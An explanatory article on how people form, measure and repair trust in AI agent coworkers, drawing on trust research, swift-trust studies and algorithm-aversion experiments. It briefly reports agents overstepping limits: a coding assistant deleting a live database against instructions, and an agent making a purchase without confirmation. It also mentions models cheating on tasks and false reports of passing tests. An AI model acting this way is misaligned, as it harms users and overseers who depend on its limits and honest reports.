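# How human teams form and repair trust in AI agent coworkers

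## What trust in an AI coworker means and how it is measured

An AI agent coworker is an AI system that carries out multi-step work for a human team, takes actions such as editing files or running commands, and reports on what it has done. Trust in such an agent is a person's willingness to depend on it when a failure would have consequences. For decades before language models could do office work, psychologists studied trust between colleagues, and engineers studied trust in autopilots and factory controllers. Most of the vocabulary comes from that research. Interest has since moved to AI. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people teaming with AI and found that only performance came up more often than trust.

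Suppose a developer named Maya asks a coding agent to fix her company's payroll software, which rounds overtime pay incorrectly. The agent reports that it found the fault, changed three files and ran the tests, which all passed. Maya can read the changes before they go live, or she can rely on the agent's report.

Trust is a team member's willingness to depend on the agent. Reliance is what the team member does, which here means accepting the agent's work with or without checking it. Reliability is how often the agent does this kind of task correctly and within its instructions. Calibration is how closely the team member's trust or reliance matches that reliability. People often use these words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion in the research.

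### Trust and what would justify it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Most later work starts from this definition. Trust requires something to be at stake, so accepting an agent's work would take no trust if a person could undo any mistake instantly and without loss. The paper also separates trust from cooperation, since people work with colleagues they distrust when a manager would punish any betrayal. It separates trust from predictability too, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable but not trusted with it.

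Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust covers parties who seem to act with a will of their own, which excludes an autopilot. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See dropped that condition and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow. Mayer's "willingness" is closer to an intention, but both definitions separate trust from the act of relying on someone or something.

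Trustworthiness is a property of the other party: the qualities that would justify trust. Mayer and colleagues divided it into three parts.

- **Ability** is skill within some domain. An agent that is good at payroll code may be poor at tax law.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable.

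Benevolence is hard to apply to machines. Lee and See argued that automation has only its designers' intentions, so they asked what purpose the designers built it for. Whether that still covers a language-model agent is an open question, but Maya doesn't have to settle it. She can ask whether the agent stayed within its instructions and whether its report is true, which are questions of both integrity and ability. The difference between the two matters when something goes wrong, because people may see a failure as a lack of skill (a competence violation) or as dishonesty (an integrity violation).

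A single success rate leaves out much of what makes an agent reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how much harm failures do. One of its consistency measures takes the share *p* of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the other scores 1, while one that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task scores 0.36, even though both have an overall success rate of 80%. Maya could learn which of the first agent's tasks to check, but the second agent might fail on any run. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly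 over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose.

Trust is miscalibrated when it is higher than the agent's reliability warrants (over-trust) or lower (under-trust). Lee and See added two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the agent's capability changes, so someone who trusts an 80% reliable agent about as much as a 99% reliable one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or time. Maya might trust the agent's rounding fixes but not its database changes, or trust it less in the week after an update. If she met the agent only this morning, she has at most swift trust, the provisional trust people give strangers in a temporary team because of their roles.

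### Distrusting an agent and relying on it anyway

A person can rely fully on an agent they trust little. Suppose Maya has doubts about the agent, but the monthly payroll run is ten minutes away, nobody else is free, and the old code will certainly underpay people. She approves the agent's change without reading it. Lee and See describe the reverse, in which an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

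*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) describes computer science graduate students in a position similar to Maya's. In interviews, they reported using AI constantly despite distrusting it. They trusted human teaching assistants more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. The study included only eight students and relied on their own accounts of their AI use instead of observing it. Still, the mechanism is plausible. If people use an AI because it is available, making it more accurate or making them warier of it may do little to change how much they use it.

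Surveys of programmers show a similar pattern. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 80% of developers used AI tools and 29% trusted their accuracy. That gap may have narrowed since, because Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) mentions growing confidence in the newer results. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its 2026 report and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, while only 48% always verified it before committing it to the project's shared history. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 48% neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. This need not be alarming, because few human colleagues would earn full trust either, and skipping some checks can be sensible.

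The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about older automation. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

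Misuse differs from over-trust, since Maya misuses the agent at her deadline without trusting it much. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate work without considering how this affects human performance. Giving one developer the output of ten agents to approve would probably count.

### What an agent adds to older automation

An autopilot holds a heading, whereas Maya's agent decided which files to open, what counted as the fault and which tests to run. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between traditional automation, which repeats tasks by fixed rules, and AI, which makes decisions in situations that are new to it. An agent may also take a different route when it repeats a task, so watching it once is a weak guide to what it will do next time. It may take steps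 that nobody wanted. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

An AI coworker also works for long stretches with nobody watching. Lee and See noted that people can judge some automation without depending on it. For instance, an operator can check the targets a system highlights against the raw picture. But people can judge automation that acts, such as a pump controller, only by letting it act. Lee and See suggested that this partly explains why trust in such controllers did not fully recover after their reliability improved: operators had returned to manual control and could not see the improvement. A coding agent also acts, so a team that stops using one after a bad week may not see any later improvement.

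Unlike a pump controller, the agent also reports on its own work. Maya's evidence that the tests passed is the agent's statement that they passed, and unless she goes looking, the agent is her only source on most of what happened in those forty minutes. She could rerun the tests or read a log of the agent's commands, but that is already a check, and it takes time and effort. If she accepts a false report, it misleads her about both this task and the agent's reliability, which she needs to know before the next task.

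### Four measures and their blind spots

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces a typical one, in which people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on a twelve-item trust scale and its three-item short form both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and that the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

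The item "The system is reliable", however, comes with a list of related words that includes honesty, friendship and love, so researchers can't tell from a low score whether the person doubts the agent's skill or its truthfulness. Five of the questionnaire's twelve items are about deception, suspicion or harm, but the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) argued that distrust may be separate from trust and need its own measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), a robot study, warns that questionnaires filled in afterwards may miss how trust shifts from moment to moment. Above all, researchers can't judge calibration from a trust score until they compare it with the agent's actual reliability.

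Experiments that measure trust through behaviour usually count how often a person accepts the AI's recommendations. This count can mislead because it doesn't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and two people each accept 90 of its answers. The first accepts 88 right answers and 2 wrong ones, while the second accepts 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Both acceptance rates match the AI's accuracy, but the second person did no better at separating right answers from wrong ones than someone accepting 90% at random.

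*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice, so a study has to score the two separately. From 729 search results, the review kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices. The experiments also differ from work with an agent coworker, because participants judge one recommendation at a time, whereas an agent coworker hands over finished work containing many small decisions that nobody else has looked at.

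The rate of checking is closer to Maya's situation. It measures how often she opens the files before accepting them. It records what people do under real pressure but not how well they do it, so a ten-second scroll counts the same as a careful reading. It also doesn't show why people check. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that agents now rank among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, while manual checks still decide what reaches production. Developers may make these checks because they doubt the agent, or just because company policy requires it.

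Permissions granted are the measure that suits agents best, but reviews of the field cover them least. Many agents ask before they take certain steps, and a person's decision to allow one is called an action approval. A researcher can count how many requests a person approves, or note when the person lets the agent proceed without asking. The nearest older measure is delegation, which Li and colleagues list among the behavioural signs of trust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with a machine, which gives some support for using permissions to measure trust. But permissions don't always reflect trust, because people can click "allow"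 out of habit, an administrator may have chosen the settings, and a standing permission stays in force after a person stops trusting the agent.

### When a check pays

None of these measures says how much checking would be right. Simple expected-cost arithmetic gives a first answer. Let *r* be the agent's reliability, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from a missed error and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, Maya expects to lose (1 − *r*) × *L* per task. With one, she pays *c* and still loses (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*) × *L* to errors that slip through. So she should check when

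*d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check finds 80% of errors, a missed error costs $500 to fix, and each check costs $5 of Maya's time. If the agent is right 98% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × $500 = $8, which is more than it costs. At 99.5% accuracy, it saves only $2. Checking breaks even at 98.75% accuracy, or one error in 80 tasks.

In this example, trusting the agent too much costs Maya as much as trusting it too little. If she mistakes a 98% agent for a 99.5% one, she skips a $5 check worth $8 and loses $3 per task on average. If she makes the opposite mistake, she pays $5 for a check worth $2 and again loses $3. When *L* is $5,000, a check is worth $20 even on the 99.5% agent's work, so the $5 check is worth buying for either agent. A less thorough check is worth less, and a skim that finds one error in five is worth only $2 on the 98% agent's work.

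The cost *c* includes more than wages. The National Academies committee, drawing on work by Chiou and Lee, noted that it can make sense to rely on an AI that does a task worse than a person would if this frees the person for something more important. A single *L* averages trivial slips with disasters, which can hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Dangerous steps are better calculated separately. If an agent's request to alter a live database has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $200,000 of damage, a $5 check with the same 80% detection rate prevents an expected $16 of damage.

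The bigger difficulty is that Maya doesn't know *r* and has to estimate it. Checks are one of the few ways to do that, so early checks are worth more than the formula implies. Lee and See described what can happen without such checks in older automation, where people monitor a highly trusted system less and their trust may keep growing even though the system occasionally fails.

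## How people decide to trust an agent before it has a track record

On the first morning, Maya hasn't checked any of the agent's work yet, so she doesn't know how reliable it is. She still has to decide whether to give it access to the payroll files and how closely to read its changes. Film crews and emergency teams have the same problem when they work with strangers, and since the 1990s researchers have studied how they deal with it.

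### Acting as if trust were already there

Some groups form for a single job, have a deadline from the first day and then break up. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, argued that people in such groups have to judge each other quickly on whatever information they have, because the job would be over before they had proper evidence. So they act as if they already trust each other and adjust as they go. Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021), in *How to create trust quickly*, note that presuming trust can be self-fulfilling. If a camera operator leaves expensive equipment with a new assistant, the assistant gets a chance to look after it properly, and everyone else on the set sees that the operator was willing to take the risk.

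Most of the grounds for this trust come from outside the group. Meyerson and colleagues particularly emphasise roles. A film crew can predict what an assistant will do when the director calls for a take without knowing the assistant's character. Knowing someone's profession or industry also reduces uncertainty faster than evidence could. A small labour pool helps, since anyone who behaves badly will soon meet the same people again. Whoever assembled the team also has a reputation, and presumably chose its members with some care.

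Swift trust is fragile because members have no earlier good experiences to weigh against a disappointment. Meyerson and colleagues expected less trust when people behaved inconsistently or when roles were unclear.

Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999), in *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, followed 75 teams of strangers for eight weeks. Each team had four to six university students who lived in different places, worked on set tasks and communicated only by computer, so they couldn't watch each other work. Some teams seemed to develop swift trust, but Jarvenpaa and Leidner called it "very fragile and temporal". High-trust teams behaved differently from low-trust ones, though descriptive case studies can't establish whether the behaviour produced the trust or the other way round.

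Students with ready-made tasks and no bosses may trust each other more easily than employees do. In *Back to Basics*, Tucker and Panteli (2003) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company about 18 international teams and found that trust didn't always form quickly. Teams with low trust also lacked shared goals. The interviewers asked employees for examples of teams that had worked well and others that hadn't, so we can't tell from their answers how often business teams form trust quickly.

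Kroeger and colleagues compared possible sources of swift trust by surveying 172 project managers about the early stages of their last completed project. Clear roles and a good chance of working together again both predicted trust in teammates' ability, benevolence and integrity. Role clarity was especially strongly linked to trust in ability, with one standard deviation more clarity going with half a standard deviation more trust. Reputation's link to trust in ability was about a third as strong, and it had no link to trust in benevolence or integrity. Certificates and professional memberships predicted nothing once the researchers adjusted for age, team size and similar factors. Neither did acting as if trust were already in place, which fits poorly with swift trust theory.

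The managers were recalling finished projects, and people may expect to work again with teammates they already trust, so the survey can't establish cause and effect. Still, if agents are like human strangers in this respect, people should trust an agent more after reading a precise description of its role than after reading a list of its test scores.

### Four things people go on when the newcomer is a machine

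*Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming* (Haring, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) extends swift trust theory to robots. Its version has four components: the setting, imported information, the person's own tendency to trust, and surface cues. The paper is about machines with bodies, so finding equivalents of these components for a language-model agent takes some guesswork.

The setting can matter more than anything else in whether people rely on an unfamiliar agent. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, asked 50 people online how they would respond to an unfamiliar robot. 94% said they would follow it if a fire alarm was sounding and it offered to lead them out. Only 26% would hand it their ID, and 32% would unplug another robot's internet cable at its request. A typical reason for following it was not knowing where else to go, which is reliance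 without much trust. For Maya, the setting is a company code repository where the agent already has an account, and a payroll deadline is approaching. She may infer from the account that somebody approved the agent, and the deadline gives her a reason to use it even if nobody did.

Imported information is what people already know, or think they know, from other sources or their own past. In the robot studies by Weerawardhana and colleagues, one participant was reminded of the little robots in *Star Wars*. The name of an agent's maker and people's experience with other chatbots are more relevant, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. Maya may have had two years of good answers from chatbots without ever letting one change a file, and models from the same maker can differ widely in how often they cheat on tasks.

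Some people also trust strangers more readily than others. In *Is Anybody Out There?* (1998), Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner found that this tendency had a steady effect on trust in virtual teams, but Kroeger and colleagues found no effect after their adjustments. A developer's general attitude to AI probably affects their trust in agents in a similar way. If two developers start with very different levels of trust in the same agent for the same work, at most one of those levels matches how reliable the agent is.

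People can observe an agent's surface cues straight away. Patel, Phillips and Lazzara (2022) hypothesised in *Updating the paradigm* that human-like cues would raise swift trust in robots. Weerawardhana and colleagues found mixed results when they showed 46 people videos of two robots, one with a partly human shape and one that looked like a box on wheels. More people would follow the human-like robot out of a fire (93% against 79%), but fewer would unplug a cable for it (66% against 88%) or give it their ID (25% against 38%). Some participants wanted a robot with the presence of a policeman in an emergency, but otherwise found the small, box-like one cute and unthreatening.

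An agent's surface cues are fluent writing, a tidy report, and perhaps a human name and job title, since it has no body to judge. A human colleague's clear explanation of a payroll bug is some evidence that they understood it, but a language model can write an equally clear explanation of a fix that doesn't work. A title such as "senior payroll engineer" is even weaker evidence, because anyone setting up the agent can type it in.

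### Two robots and a three-minute silence

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) looked for these influences in people working with robots. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter for an experiment in a former department store in Bristol. Each participant searched a large room for imaginary gas leaks alongside two small wheeled robots, and called one over whenever they had to inspect a damaged pipe together. The robots seemed autonomous, but two experimenters steered them. For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls for three minutes mid-search.

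In interviews afterwards, one participant dismissed the robots as toys, while another thought they looked like well-made Mars rovers. One assumed that the university wouldn't have brought in a machine it expected to fail. Some impressions had little to do with the robots' qualities. Participants complained that one robot was much slower than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed. They also did more joint inspections with the blue robot, apparently because it happened to set off in the same direction as they did.

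By the end, participants whose robots had gone silent reported less trust than those whose robots had responded throughout. Some attributed the silence to a signal fault or a more urgent task, while others found the robots rude or selfish. One person first suspected a communications error and started to wonder about the robots' integrity only after three or four failed calls. When the robots responded again, some participants regained part of their trust, which one described as "half trust".

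Most of the 22 participants in the Bristol experiment named capability as the most important element of trust in a robot, and about a quarter named integrity. In the student teams, however, Jarvenpaa and colleagues found that perceived integrity strongly predicted trust early on. People may start by judging a machine on skill and consider its honesty only when it disappoints them. The Bristol experiment is weak evidence for this because it was small and involved no language models, but people have to interpret a similar silence when a coding agent works for forty minutes without an update.

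### An AI newcomer with good references

*My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) compared initial trust in an AI teammate with initial trust in a human one. The 127 participants, mostly students, imagined working in marketing for a publisher, on a team of five organising an author's book tour. In the scenario, the team's data analyst left for another project and a newcomer named Dawn took over. Dawn was an AI agent for 59 participants and a human for the other 68. The rest of Dawn's profile was the same for both groups, including an award, a list of strengths and praise from former colleagues.

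| Average score, from 1 to 5 | AI newcomer | Human newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Cognitive trust (confidence in competence and reliability) | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Emotional trust (for example, feeling free to discuss difficulties) | 3.58 | 4.02 |

The gaps in trustworthiness and emotional trust were statistically significant, but the gap in cognitive trust was not. Georganta and Ulfert measured trustworthiness as a single score, without separate results for ability, benevolence and integrity, so it's unclear which of these people thought the AI lacked. The results for emotional and cognitive trust are weak evidence that it was benevolence more than ability. But with a sample of this size, the study could easily have missed a real gap of a quarter of a point in cognitive trust, which is nearly as large as the gap in trustworthiness.

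Participants also chose how the team should divide its tasks and respond to a change of plan, and their choices didn't differ between the two versions of Dawn. This is weak evidence, because the average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, which left little room for anyone to show less trust in the AI. The options were also about how the team makes decisions, such as whether a supervisor assigns the tasks, so they hardly tested whether people would rely on Dawn's work.

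Dawn's references also matter. Participants had never worked with Dawn, but they had a glowing secondhand account of Dawn's record, and one of the cognitive trust questions referred directly to that record. People might trust an agent less if it came with only a name and a text box.

The emotional gap seems to persist in real interaction. RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* describes an experiment in which either a person or an AI joined a small team for a brainstorming task. Teams with an AI were less cohesive, and people identified less with the AI than with their human teammates. Team size may matter too, since *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta, 2024) found no difference in team trust between human-only and human-AI teams of three.

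These comparisons don't show that people trust a new AI too little, because people could trust it less than a new human colleague and still trust it more than they should. Dawn did no work, so there was no record of reliability to compare the scores with. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues conclude in an overview of human-AI teams that trust in AI tends to fall over time because people overestimate its capabilities at first. In some experiments, people rely heavily on language models from the first trial.

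### What stands behind a job title

Bechky (2006), in *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, found that roles on film sets organise the day's work and also carry over from one production to the next. A new gaffer, the crew's chief lighting technician, has usually learned the job on other sets and will want work on more of them. The crew trust that history along with the title, so trust in an agent's role may depend on how much comparable history the agent has.

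The agent has had a kind of training, but Maya can infer less from it than from a person's. If a person has learned to repair a complicated overtime rule, she can safely assume that they also know to leave a live database alone when told to. An agent may have the first ability without the second, as when Replit's assistant deleted a database despite its instructions. People may not notice that the second ability is missing, since certificates mattered little to the project managers in Kroeger and colleagues' survey.

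A widely used model may have a better-documented record than any contractor, because thousands of people have tried the same version. But a contractor who lies about test results risks their reputation and future work, and the chance of working together again was one of the best predictors of swift trust in that survey. Maya will probably use the agent again tomorrow, but it's far from clear that this affects what the agent does today.

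Sanctions have the same weakness. Maya's company can cut the agent's permissions or stop using it, which limits the damage from a second failure. With a human, the threat of dismissal also helps prevent a first failure. A company can threaten to drop the agent's maker, but that gives the maker, not the agent, a reason to be careful.

Clear roles are the part of the theory that fits agents best. A company can specify which files an agent may change and enforce that limit in software, which gives it more control than it has over most contractors. But agents also combine roles that human teams often separate. Maya's agent wrote the fix, chose the tests and reported the result. Many teams would give at least one of those jobs to someone else, who could catch the first person's mistakes.

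### Whether someone else's vetting is enough

One reply is that the agent doesn't need a career or a conscience if someone competent has vetted it. Temporary groups rely on the judgment of whoever hired their members, and Maya can similarly rely on her employer or the agent's maker. Both have reputations to lose, and customers can sue them.

It's a good reply, partly because vetting an agent can be far more thorough than interviewing a person. In the earlier example, checking stopped being worthwhile once the agent made fewer than one error in 80 tasks. If errors are independent, an agent with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 239 similar tasks without a mistake. So Maya would need to see about that many tasks in a row without a mistake to be fairly confident that she could stop checking. At one task a day, that would take most of a working year, while a maker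 could run the same number of tests in an afternoon.

Backing from a specialist makes people more willing to trust an agent, though perhaps by less than a manager would hope. Weerawardhana and colleagues asked their 50 online participants to reconsider, assuming that a specialist such as a security guard or maintenance officer had deployed the robot. The share willing to hand over their ID rose from 26% to 38%, and the share willing to unplug the cable from 32% to 44%. Most still refused each request, and some of the increase may come from asking the same people twice. Participants cared most about whether the organisation behind the robot specialised in the task and had a good reputation. One pointed out that the robot could be lying, as could an agent that says it is company-approved.

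Vetting can also miss what Maya needs to know. The maker's tests probably didn't include her company's payroll code, and last month's results may not hold after an update. The maker also has a reason to present the results favorably, because it is selling the agent.

A more basic problem is that people may be trusting a vetting process that never happened. The participant in Bristol who trusted the university's choice was guessing, and the robots weren't autonomous. Other people in Weerawardhana and colleagues' studies made up an official purpose for a robot they knew nothing about. Maya could just as easily assume that the IT department had tested an agent that a colleague had simply installed. The agent's account shows only that somebody created it. To find out more, she can ask who tested this version, on what kind of work, and who is responsible if it fails.

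## How correct work and honest errors change trust

After a week, Maya has seen the agent get some tasks right and others wrong, so she no longer has to rely on its job title or its maker's reputation to judge it. Some of its errors were honest. It misread an overtime rule or broke a calculation but hid nothing. People usually treat such errors as competence violations. Each one should lower her trust a little, and each correct fix should raise it. Researchers have tried to measure the size of these changes and whether people end up with roughly the right amount of trust.

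### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count of successes and failures. Trust is a number from 0 to 1, and a Beta distribution (a standard probability curve for quantities in that range) describes where it probably lies. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, give the model in a simple form:

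trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s·n_s, 1 + w_f·n_f)

Here n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures so far, and the weights w_s and w_f set how much each success or failure counts for a particular person. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, so trust starts at 0.5 when there is no record.

Suppose a success counts 1 for Maya and a failure counts 3. After nine successes and one failure, the parameters are 10 and 4, so her mean trust is 10/14, or 0.71, while the agent's success rate is 90%. After ten more successes, her mean trust is 20/24, or 0.83, while the agent's success rate is 95%.

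| Agent's record | Success rate | Mean trust if a failure counts 3 | Mean trust if a failure counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 successes | 100% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 9 successes, 1 failure | 90% | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 19 successes, 1 failure | 95% | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Trust lags behind the success rate even when failures get no extra weight, because the model starts from a neutral 0.5. The extra weight accounts for the rest of the gap and also slows recovery. Maya's trust was 0.91 before the failure, and the agent would need 30 successes in a row to restore it.

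More experience eventually makes the neutral start irrelevant, but it doesn't remove the effect of the weights. Guo and Yang show that if an agent's reliability stays at *r*, mean trust settles at

*r*·w_s / (*r*·w_s + (1 − *r*)·w_f)

With Maya's weights, her trust in a 95% reliable agent levels off at 0.86, however long they work together. This is under-trust only if 0.86 means she expects the agent to succeed 86% of the time, and a trust rating doesn't necessarily mean that.

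The formula also assumes that Maya notices every failure. If she misses one, she counts it as a success. If an agent is right 90% of the time and she catches all its errors, her trust settles at 0.75. If she catches a third of them, it settles at 0.91, close to the agent's actual reliability, because the extra weight she gives the failures she sees roughly offsets the ones she misses. If she only skims and catches one in five, it settles at 0.94. So how carefully she checks can determine whether she trusts the agent too little or too much, even if her weights stay the same.

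Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The drones detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Failures affected trust more than successes did for most participants, and most also started with a favourable view of the drones. The model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.10 for an adapted version of a model by Lee and Moray (1992), which calculated trust from its previous level, how well the task went and whether the automation had failed.

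Some people didn't fit the model. Guo and Yang called one group "disbelievers", including four participants who reported almost no trust throughout, and another "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. A team can't expect good work alone to win over a disbeliever. The model may also be less useful in groups. When Musaffar and colleagues adapted it to 25 three-person teams working with an AI, its predictions of how members divided their trust were less accurate than assuming equal shares.

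### What the count leaves out

In this model, one failure in ten tasks has the same effect on trust whether it comes first or last. Real people may give more weight to recent outcomes. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports exploratory analyses in which trust generally grew as people watched an AI predict accurately. But when someone relied on the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped on the next task, and their own predictions got worse too.

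The count also weights all failures equally. A misspelled comment in the code and a month of underpaid wages both add one to n_f. The model cannot represent a fix that is mostly right, an agent that improves after an update, or a mistake discovered only when employees open their payslips. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes clear success or failure, constant ability, and immediate feedback, but a coding agent often breaks all three assumptions.

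### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Earlier research on automation also found that visible errors badly damage trust. According to *Perfection Not Required* (2021), Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people distrusted an automated system more after seeing it make errors, unless someone explained why it might make them. Those explanations also increased trust and reliance when the system didn't deserve it.

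Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lost confidence in a statistical algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They often avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human. In the Beta model, this means w_f was larger for the algorithm. Avoiding the algorithm leads to worse forecasts if it is more accurate than the human, as evidence-based algorithms generally are.

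In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found nearly the opposite. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This held for numerical estimates about an image, forecasts of which songs would be popular, and even forecasts of romantic attraction.

Much of the conflict between findings of algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion can be explained by whether people have already seen the algorithm make an error. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, argue that appreciation is more likely at first, when people have only general expectations of algorithms, and that aversion follows once they see an error. They also note that people favour algorithms more for quantitative tasks than for subjective ones.

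Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Maya is an experienced developer who could fix the payroll code herself, so for both reasons she should be less inclined than a novice to defer to the agent.

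Neither pattern is universal. *In Praise of Computation* reports that, across a range of settings, people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm were about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others didn't change their preference.

People also think less of human experts who fail. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a technician's failure lowered people's ratings of the technician on all eight measures, while their trust in the AI involved did not change significantly. The researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed from each other, so the result doesn't show that the human took more of the blame. Still, if Maya approves a faulty fix, her colleagues might trust her less and the agent about as much as before.

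### One bad investment

Han and Ko also ran experiments on both first impressions and reactions to an error, using South Korean adults who had invested in funds. In the first experiment, 189 people read identical investment advice from either certified experts or an AI adviser. They trusted the AI more, rating it 4.79 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.44 for the experts.

The second experiment had 294 participants and three rounds of advice. Everyone received good advice in round one. In round two, about a third received good advice again, while the rest learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Before round three, half of them read an explanation of the loss, such as a decline in biotech shares.

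That one error lowered trust in the adviser by roughly 0.95 points in round two, compared with an adviser who had stayed accurate. People with more financial knowledge reacted more strongly. But trust in the AI didn't fall significantly further than trust in the human adviser. This result doesn't support Han and Ko's conclusion that trust in AI is especially sensitive to errors. It doesn't refute Dietvorst and colleagues either, since each participant in the financial experiment judged a single adviser rather than choosing between a human and an algorithm.

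Then trust came back, and in fact ended up higher than it had started:

| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Round one | Round three |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error without explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

Han and Ko report that people who read the explanation regained significantly more trust between rounds two and three than the other group that saw an error. But both groups started and finished at nearly the same levels, which implies that the explanation group had lost more trust in round two, before anyone had read the explanation. So it's hard to say how much the explanation helped.

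The quick recovery also doesn't fit the Beta model. With Maya's weights, trust is 0.67 after one success, 0.33 after a failure and 0.43 after another success. Even if failures counted the same as successes, trust wouldn't return to 0.67 that quickly. One likely reason for the difference is that the investments were hypothetical. Participants might have been slower to forgive an adviser who had lost their own savings.

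### Errors on easy tasks

Suppose the agent fixes a difficult overtime rule, then miscounts the rows in a short table. Many people would find the miscount alarming, and they would have good reason to if the agent were human.

Suppose a good developer fails 1% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a weak developer fails 20% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. If Maya initially thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be good or weak, one failure on a hard task lowers the chance that they are good to 33%, and one failure on an easy task lowers it to about 5%. This reasoning works because people who can't do easy tasks usually can't do hard ones either. It may not work for an AI, which might fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at ones they find hard.

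Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems that humans do. They used school maths problems on which ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, scored 82%, compared with 67% for people. Its errors had no relation to how hard humans found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that were hard for humans, but they assumed a weaker link than they did for other people. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed a problem that humans find easy than after it failed a hard one.

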